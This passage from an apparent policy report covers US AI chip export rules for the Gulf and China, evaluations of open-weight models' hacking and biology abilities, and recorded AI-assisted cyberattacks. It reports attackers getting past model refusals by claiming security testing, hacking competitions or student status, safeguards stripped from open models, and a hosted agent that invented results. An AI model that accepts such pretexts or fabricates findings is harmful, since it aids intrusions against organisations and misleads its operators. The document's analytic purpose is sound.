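In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and to Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each may buy chips with the computing power of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) calls the Qatar order larger than these approvals. QAI's order has more chips but may not have more computing power. If each GB300 counts as one B300, 35,000 of them have a combined rating of 1.9 billion TPP, compared with 1.6 billion for 100,000 H100s.

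| | Qatar | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked buyer | QAI | G42 | Humain |
| Chips for that buyer | Up to 100,000, type unstated | 35,000 GB300-equivalents in 2025; license-free purchases from July 2026 | 35,000 GB300-equivalents |
| FLOP in a 90-day run | 2.7 to 9.3 × 10²⁶ | About 3.2 × 10²⁶ from the 2025 approval | About 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| American companies in the country | Up to 200,000 chips | Eight named firms, license-free | A planned 500-megawatt site for xAI |

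The United States can use export licenses to delay a foreign buyer's access to chips, as it did with the Emirati company G42. *US approves some Nvidia chip sales to UAE* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a May 2025 plan to approve up to 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42. The UAE was to match the value of the chips with investment in the United States. The first licenses, issued about five months later, went to American companies, and G42 had to wait until November.

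In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into a favored group of countries in its export regulations. The effect on AI chips depends on the buyer, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). Emirati government agencies, including the defense ministry and the armed forces, can now receive advanced chips without a license, as can eight American companies, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can do so for 270 days, until 6 April 2027 (Mondaq, *Moving Up The Country Ladder*, 2026). To continue after that, they must have become American companies or won a new approval. Rules against military-intelligence and weapons uses on behalf of embargoed countries still apply.

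The exemption for government agencies matters most for proliferation, because it lets a foreign military own frontier chips without applying for a license that an American official could refuse. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that G42 expects American investors to own most of the company. The UAE's national security adviser now controls it. American ownership would make G42's managers easier to prosecute or sue, but Emirati police and soldiers could still enter its data centers in Abu Dhabi.

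An American official told the Journal that the UAE had proved a reliable ally by fighting alongside the United States against Iran. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that this does not prove the UAE can keep a data center secure. The adviser who controls G42 had also helped arrange a $500 million investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Democrats see a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. The UAE's better status is therefore weak evidence that the risk of misuse there has fallen.

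### Chips abroad under American management

American companies are due to operate twice as many chips in Qatar as QAI owns. For those chips, the host supplies land, power and permits, while the operator decides who gets an account and what the software allows. A Qatari ministry could rent some of the machines and train a model on them with the operator's consent. Unlike QAI, the ministry would have to explain its work if the operator noticed something suspicious, and the operator could stop the job.

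A government can order a company on its territory to hand over data, or it can send soldiers to seize the company's chips. Seizure would give it the hardware but not the operator's passwords or staff. With time and skilled engineers, it could probably wipe many of the machines and install its own software. But every other American supplier would see the seizure, and the host would lose access to new chips, parts and cloud services all at once. The threat of that loss works best on a state that expects to buy much more.

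The larger danger may be quiet theft of models. A company that serves a closed model from Doha or Abu Dhabi puts a copy of its weights on machines that the host can physically reach. An intelligence service that copied the weights would have the model's capabilities permanently, and the operator and Washington might never find out. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that his company had met "very strict conditions" to get its Emirati licenses, according to NDTV Profit. Such conditions matter because the sites are large. The UAE campus where OpenAI is the main tenant is planned at five gigawatts, and Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) describes Humain's 500-megawatt project as xAI's first hub outside the United States.

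### Compute rented from a distance

A customer that rents chips owns no hardware but keeps any model it trains on them after the lease ends. Chinese companies used this route for years. American rules in 2023 barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly cover data centers in other countries that sold computing time to such companies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years, and that he believed much of it was for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

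The Commerce Department moved to restrict this route in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a license requirement for advanced chips bound for any data center outside the United States that gives firms from embargoed countries or Macau a large volume of compute. The threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), which the National Law Review equates to 758 H100, 334 B200 or 223 B300 chips. The threshold applies to a single site or to several that share work over a network. Officials will decide on license applications case by case.

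The requirement also covers indirect customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that it applies, for example, when a data center rents to a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one. Chip sellers must obtain the data center's own customer checks, including who owns each customer. If the data center refuses, officials presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies to chips already installed, so a data center needs a license if it later starts serving Chinese companies. Existing providers got 90 days to obtain one.

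The rule leaves some gaps. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes an exemption for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, but not for any that generate text, images or software. Compute that a Chinese company rents inside the United States also falls outside the rule, because nobody has exported the chips. Companies can still do substantial training below the threshold. On the assumptions used for Qatar, a company that rented just under 758 H100s could produce about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. That is a tenth of GPT-4's total, but at that rate the company could match DeepSeek-V3's in about five months. A company could also rent from several unconnected providers and spread its experiments among them.

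The bureau also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports every month who received which chips and how many. The exemption rests on the assumption that the parent company will keep control of the chips.

Officials said the rule was meant to prevent evasion by stopping companies that cannot buy the chips from renting them. They also cited hazardous uses, and the bureau warns that advanced models could help embargoed states build weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export regime. Individual companies may be added to the Entity List, which names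 foreign parties that American exporters may not supply without a license.

These controls target China and other embargoed states. The data center control does not stop an Indonesian or Saudi company from renting thousands of chips to train a dangerous model for itself. Officials could in principle use the five-country licenses to prevent this, since they weigh national security when they review them. But the bureau's published criteria concern diversion and the strength of each country's own export controls. The rule therefore reduces the number of Chinese developers with large clusters and leaves other countries' developers mostly alone.

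### Models served from American soil

Foreign users lose access to a hosted model if the provider closes their account or the government forbids the service. The US government exercised this kind of control in June 2026, when it sent letters requiring a license to export Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which were among the strongest available.

Washington can single out a particular model in a letter to its developer. No general rule now controls closed model weights, since the November 2026 rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on them. The June letters are good evidence that Washington can make foreign access to a named model depend on its permission, but they don't show that it can undo what customers have already learned. Someone who has collected a model's outputs can still use them for distillation after the account closes.

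By tightening control over hosted models, letters like these may also push foreign governments toward the kinds of access that are hardest to withdraw. A ministry that builds its services on a hosted American model now has reason to fear a sudden license requirement. Its alternatives are its own chips and an open-weight model, probably a Chinese one, that Washington cannot switch off.

### Sales to China, legal and illegal

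The United States has also opened a legal route for chips to China itself. In January 2026 it replaced a presumption that it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. The conditions in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) include these:

- the chip must have a rating below 21,000 TPP, which admits the H200 but excludes the B200;
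- shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States;
- sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them;
- an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment;
- the buyer must screen its remote users, and the license applicant must list those from China and several other restricted countries.

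The volume limit depends on how many chips Nvidia ships to American customers. If it shipped them 400,000 H200s, it could ship up to 200,000 to China, enough for 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That would be twice QAI's allocation of equivalent chips, and Chinese companies already publish the strongest open-weight models. The bureau argues that the conditions will keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. Even if they do, the chips may still help Chinese developers train better models and release them for anyone to use.

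The bureau kept its presumption of refusal for sales to Chinese companies outside China, so on paper a Chinese company had better prospects of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur. This may be because officials can more easily count and test shipments from the United States to China, but it fits poorly with the rule's aim of limiting Chinese computing power.

Smuggling is harder to measure, because only failed attempts leave a clear record. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a Center for a New American Security report, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. The median estimate, 140,000, exceeds QAI's entire allocation. The range is wide enough to support either the view that smuggling is a minor problem or the view that it undid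 much of the policy.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) recounts reports that the company Megaspeed made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. CSIS's figures for the AI Diffusion Rule imply a price of about $25,000 per H100-equivalent, so $12 billion would buy about 480,000 of them. If a tenth reached China, that would be about 48,000, close to the full allowance the rule would have given a middle-tier country. But the reports are allegations, and the tenth is only an assumption.

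The surge of chip imports into Southeast Asia is ambiguous for the same reason. Trade figures show that the chips arrived, but not whether Chinese users rented them there or smugglers moved them on. Until November 2026 renting was easier than smuggling, and many companies read the rules as allowing it. Officials now say it was never legal when a Chinese company was the main user. Holland & Knight reports that officials are urging companies that read the rules differently to disclose these rentals voluntarily, which could produce much better data on who used the chips.

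Whoever obtains diverted chips has everything that QAI would have, but without security terms, monitoring or a relationship that Washington could threaten to end. A user who rents chips gets only the models it trains or runs before someone cuts off its access.

### Would hosts buy Chinese chips instead?

The Gulf deals give some support to the adoption-first claim that a country refused US technology would turn to Huawei. G42 broke with Huawei and Humain has publicly promised not to buy its equipment, so both companies evidently saw Chinese suppliers as a real alternative or knew that Washington did.

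The case depends on how many chips China can spare, and figures from 2025 suggest it was very few. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Qatar's deal alone covers 300,000, and Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 in Israel by 2030, according to the Wall Street Journal. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Chinese production has probably grown since. But Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and pay smugglers for them, which they would have little reason to do if Huawei had plenty to sell at home.

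American pressure also makes Chinese chips less attractive abroad. The bureau's warning about Huawei's Ascend chips applies to users anywhere in the world, because the bureau believes Huawei probably made the chips with American technology and without a license. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) concludes that data centers that want to comply would have to stop using the chips until they confirm a license exists. Penalties include prison and the loss of export privileges. The warning is strongest against countries that want American chips. A country that has already been refused them has less to lose by buying from Huawei, so heavy restrictions on American chip exports could weaken the warning.

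The effect of refusing to sell American chips also depends on the size of the order. A government might need a few hundred chips to run a strong open-weight model for its ministries, and Huawei could probably supply that many even while demand in China exceeded supply. Refusing American chips would therefore do little to keep that government from running models. Refusal would have more effect on a host that wanted a cluster of 100,000 chips. If the host could get only a tenth as many chips from China, each half as fast, it would have a twentieth of the compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the host would reach that ability about 2.7 years later than with the American chips. If it falls sixfold a year, the delay would be about 1.7 years.

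On these assumptions, the large Gulf deals move their hosts from running other people's models toward training their own, which a Chinese offer could not yet have done. The substitution argument is much stronger for small deals and for models, which China can supply without limit. It will also grow stronger for large deals if Chinese factories catch up. The new licenses for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries should test the argument. If their data centers start filling with Ascend chips while Washington delays approvals, defenders of exports will have evidence they lacked in 2025.

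## What tests show a downloaded model lets its holder do

Controlled tests show fairly well what the best open-weight models can do to a computer network, but much less about what they can do in biology. Most of the tests measure a model working alone, so they reveal little about how much it adds to a skilled person's abilities.

### Measuring the lag on cyber tasks

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison of the hacking abilities of open and closed models. The paper puts two Chinese models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed models. In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months.

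AISI gave open and closed models the same tasks, matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it, and counted the months between their releases. Seventy of the tasks each tested a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI sorted these into four levels of difficulty by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight normally take an expert with ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier.

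AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan.

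The headline range for the gap fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones, a cyber range, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than narrow tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

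AISI warns against applying its figure to other abilities, because it tested only hacking. Results from its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), support this warning. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matches the model to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months. But it finds GLM-5.2's overall ability closer to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months.

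CAISI combines benchmark results by estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) and finds the values that best fit all the scores. This lets CAISI compare models tested on different benchmarks, though a single number can hide large differences on particular tasks. On CAISI's published scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model that solved a task half the time would solve it ten times in eleven.

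| Open-weight model | Evaluator and ability | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
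| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, overall | Not stated | About 8 months |

### Stronger open models since June 2026

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven of ten.

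With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent (95 percent confidence interval). Still, the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in. Their simulated network had no defenders, did not penalize actions that would set off alarms, and contained an attack path its designers had deliberately included.

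Kimi K3 did much worse at writing new attack software. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser and scores how close it comes to exploiting each one. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target's machine. The strongest closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

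GLM-5.3, Zhipu AI's next model, seems to have narrowed that gap. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it is strong at building complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has a commercial interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. The security research firm Irregular gave a more restrained assessment, finding that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading systems. The lag on Epoch AI's cyber index, mentioned earlier, is also GLM-5.3's, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

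The evaluation company Vals AI found a smaller difference in two simulated break-ins. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a DeepSeek model met 73 percent of the objectives, while OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met 81 percent. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to use one company's network to reach another's, the difference was larger, with the DeepSeek model meeting 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model 27. A test with many easier objectives makes models look alike, so these scores are compatible with the DeepSeek model being several months behind.

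All these comparisons may understate what an attacker gains by downloading a model. The American and joint tests measured closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. Holders of an open-weight model can remove its built-in safeguards. For an attacker, a weaker model that always cooperates may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses or reports the account. GLM-5.2 often cooperates even unmodified. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks.

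### Biology: written tests and a laboratory trial

In 2025 OpenAI tested how much a determined user could add to an open-weight model's biological ability. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, it made a version that would not refuse requests, gave it web browsing, and trained it further on biology. It then asked both versions questions about what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures. The ordinary version answered 23.0 percent correctly and the enhanced one 25.7 percent. OpenAI's closed model o3, also without refusals and with browsing, scored 32.2 percent. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High level of biological ability.

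The extra work on gpt-oss-120b closed less than a third of its gap to o3. Other open models scored between 16.7 and 18.4 percent without browsing, so the release probably added a little to what people could already download. The result suggests that modifying a model has limits, but the company that did the work was testing its own model, which it wanted to publish, and someone with better data might get further. The strongest open models of 2026 are also well ahead of gpt-oss-120b, and the study cannot show how much the same work would improve them.

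AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology questions, writing laboratory protocols, and troubleshooting. Open models seem to be close behind. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that the open model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the hazardous ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so its result is better evidence about the model's safeguards than about the danger it poses.

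A correct written answer may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial published in February 2026. They gave practical laboratory tasks to 153 novices, split between a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 and a group that had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

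Those percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference of one person. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent interval for the ratio between the two rates is about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial therefore makes a tenfold advantage very unlikely for novices like these using models like these. The result is consistent with no effect, a moderate gain or a moderate loss.

The researchers also combined the results of the individual tasks, which more people completed, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance, and the interval again includes no effect. But if AI made success 1.4 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, completing all three would become 2.7 times as likely, which is just inside the range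 that the main result allows.

Novices were the right people to study for the fear that AI will let untrained individuals make a weapon, but their results are weak evidence about a team that includes experienced biologists. Such a team might gain less because it already knows most of what a model could tell it, or gain more because it can carry out good advice and recognize bad advice. The trial also does not cover models from 2026. On general benchmarks, open models had caught up with mid-2025 closed models by around the beginning of 2026, so the trial is probably a fair guide to how much a model downloaded at that time could help a novice. Today's downloadable models are stronger, and no comparable trial of them had appeared by late 2026.

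### Dating the first downloadable match

Adding the lag to the date when a closed model first reached a hazardous level gives a rough date for the first open-weight model to match it. This works best for cyber capabilities, because AISI has measured the lag and developers have announced when their models crossed the developers' own risk thresholds.

OpenAI's safety framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The company launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treats it, as a precaution, as OpenAI's first model at High. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical.

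| Level | First OpenAI model | Match if the lag is 4–7 months | Match if the lag is 6–10 months, as in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | June to September 2026 | August to December 2026 |
| Critical | GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | January to April 2027 | March to July 2027 |

The match at High seems to have come when predicted. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June and equaled GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's narrow tasks. But AISI used that comparison to calculate the four-month lag, so it can't also confirm the prediction. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 only equaled a model from November 2025, which suggests a full match came later than June.

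Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of the lag AISI measured for open models. Anthropic introduced it in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. AISI had warned that the lag could not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. A lag of four to seven months would put a match between August and November, and by 29 September Fasano and colleagues were describing GLM-5.3 as having the same kind of ability. The timing fits, but the same kind of ability does not imply the same level of ability, and Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 is often unreliable.

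AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra indicate what a downloaded model that matched the Critical level would let its holder do. The institute simulated the network of a company called Zero Energy, with modern protections and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took control of the company's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

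Those results came from conditions that favored the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections, and no people were defending the network. An error in its setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

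The first half of 2027 is a reasonable estimate for when a downloadable model will match GPT-6 Astra, but it could easily be wrong by several months. OpenAI's declaration is a company's judgment about its own model, and nobody will give an open model the same label. The date of the declaration is also somewhat arbitrary, because OpenAI had already said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. Counting from then would make the estimate about three and a half weeks earlier.

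The lag between leading models and downloadable ones may also change. OpenAI and Anthropic now restrict access to their best cyber models, so rivals have fewer outputs to use for distillation, but sales of H200 chips to China could help those rivals catch up. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, there might be no downloadable model that matches the leading ones.

### What running such a model still takes

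Running a very large model takes expensive hardware. Renting the 35 H100s that Kimi K3 needs at a minimum would cost about $84 an hour, or $2,000 a day, at the $2.40 per chip per hour assumed earlier. A government, a company or a prosperous criminal group could afford that. Most individuals would find it expensive to do for long, but they could pay a hosting company by the token (a fragment of a word, the unit in which models read and write) if they accept the risk of being monitored.

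A single attempt can be cheap. AISI estimates that a full run on The Last Ones, using 100 million tokens at the developers' list prices, would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same run costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success.

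Exported chips allow more attempts at once. QAI's chips could run many copies of Kimi K3 side by side. The extra copies would be no better at any one step, and all of them would tend to fail at the same hard steps. They would help most against many weakly defended targets.

Countries differ greatly in their access to such machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of them offer the graphics chips that AI uses. Elsewhere, institutions usually choose between running a small model on ordinary servers and sending their data abroad to a larger one. Models small enough to run on consumer hardware are weaker, and the cyber results above come from some of the strongest open models. A new data center could therefore let a government privately run models that it could previously use only through a foreign provider.

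An attacker also needs skill. The Last Ones starts after someone has gained access to the network, but a real attacker must find a target, get in, avoid detection and then do something harmful with the access. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that in March 2026 Britain's cyber security agency considered AI-run attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect. Newer models may be quieter, but AISI's tests included no human defenders. AISI also did not measure how much the models help a human attacker, so there is no cyber equivalent of the laboratory trial to show whether they help novices more than professionals.

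Making biological weapons takes a laboratory, equipment, suitable biological materials and hands-on skill, and past weapons programs found some of that skill hard to pass on in writing. A downloaded model can explain a procedure and suggest why it failed, but someone still has to get the materials and do the work. Chip exports don't supply the laboratory, equipment, materials or skill, so a country that imports a large data center gains much more help with hacking than with biology.

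## Recorded attacks and how the attackers got their models

Tests measure what a model could do for an attacker, and reports of real attacks show which models attackers chose and how they got them. In 2025 and 2026, attackers paid for hosted models, stole other customers' access to them, used models with public weights, or tried to copy hosted models by distillation. None of the cases below involved stealing the weights of a leading closed model.

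### State hackers on hosted models

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group that it detected in September 2025 and reported that November. The group built software around Anthropic's commercial coding agent and persuaded the model that the work was a test of defenses. Woodward and Rogoyski report an estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The AI scouted networks, exploited weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points.

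Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work by hand. The group's tools were simple and mostly open-source. The model mainly increased the number of targets the group could work on at once.

Other state groups used hosted models more as assistants. In November 2025 Google reported that groups from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had misused its Gemini model, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*. They asked for help with code, research and phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords. When Gemini refused, one Chinese group claimed to be playing in a hacking competition, and an Iranian group posed as students. The Iranian group also pasted in a script containing the addresses and encryption keys of its own control servers, which helped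 Google disrupt its campaign.

American chip controls cover all four countries, but their hackers still got help from a leading American model because it was hosted.

Malware can also call a hosted model while it runs. The Next Web describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that the security company ESET identified in February 2026. The program sends a description of the phone's screen to a small Gemini model, which returns the taps and swipes to make next.

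### An attack with no human in the loop

In November 2026 Google's researchers reported what they believe is the first cyberattack that AI carried out from end to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system, which the researchers named exploit_agent. The system compares the code of widely used software before and after a fix to identify the flaw, then writes an attack and launches it against sites that have not yet updated. It uses several models, some hosted by leading developers and some running on local machines.

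There is little evidence about who the operators are. Google calls them Russian-speaking because of Russian comments in the code, but Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* points out that such comments are not reliable proof of origin. One comment calls the system a "pilot", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The server held stolen data and signs that the operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, but Google did not publish how many sites they broke into. The case shows that someone has automated the process of turning a published fix into an attack, but it provides little evidence of how often the attacks work.

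### ARTEX and cheap Chinese models

ARTEX, a free hacking tool released in July 2026, contains no AI model of its own. Users state a goal in ordinary language, connect a model, and let a set of AI agents carry out the attack. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The developer withdrew the tool in October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version still circulate.

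The FBI also links ARTEX to an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which it says gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 other organizations' accounts. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes these as attempted sign-ins, so the attackers may have entered fewer accounts.

Both criminals and states use ARTEX. McCarthy and Ramati (2026) report in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, tried to use it to reach other companies through their software suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the security company CrowdStrike said that Vapor Panda, another Chinese group, used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. The FBI believes that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks. A list of victims can't confirm this, because nobody knows what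 the same people would have managed with older tools.

The FBI found that Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on attackers' own ARTEX installations. These models are capable and cheap, and they did not visibly resist when attackers described their work as security testing. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but anyone can also rent its models over a network, so their popularity does not prove that attackers downloaded them. Many of the attackers probably rented them, since ARTEX connects to outside providers and a low price per request matters most to renters.

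This makes the distinction between hosted and open-weight models less clear. The company that hosts a DeepSeek model may be in China or anywhere else outside the US government's control. If that company closes an attacker's account, the attacker can look for another host with the same weights.

### Stolen access and copied models

Some attackers gain access to hosted models by stealing API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software to a provider and determine who is billed. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, attackers used ARTEX to search the internet for badly protected AI applications and to steal and test their keys. They then used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys, at the owners' expense. Amazon, which caught the campaign with decoy servers, has moderate confidence that the groups behind it have links to China, according to Cybernews' *AI agents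 stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The AI agents' records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautioned that the attackers may not have breached all of them.

Other attackers sell the access they steal. Help Net Security reports that underground shops offer leading models and models without safeguards for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. The victims get the bill, which passed $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached $1 million in the worst case.

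In February 2026 Google reported a rise in attempts to distill models through legitimate access, according to iAfrica. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports more than 100,000 prompts meant to expose Gemini's reasoning so that someone could reproduce it in languages other than English. Google's systems countered them automatically. The choice of languages suggests users abroad but does not identify a company or a state.

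The cost would not have stopped them. At 2,000 tokens each, 100,000 answers would come to 200 million tokens, or $5,000 at the underground shops' highest price. The main obstacle is that the provider may notice the pattern. A distiller who succeeds can build a model without the original's safeguards and publish it. If DeepSeek did train on the outputs of OpenAI's o1, as many people suspect, some of the ability that ARTEX users now rent from Chinese models may have come from a hosted American one.

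Investigators sometimes conclude that AI helped an attacker without knowing which model it was. In May 2026 Google reported that, for the first time, it had found a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The group planned to use the exploit on a mass scale. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the group's own mistakes probably interfered with the plan, while Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that Google's early discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack.

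| Attacker | Route to the model | Work done by AI | Known damage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
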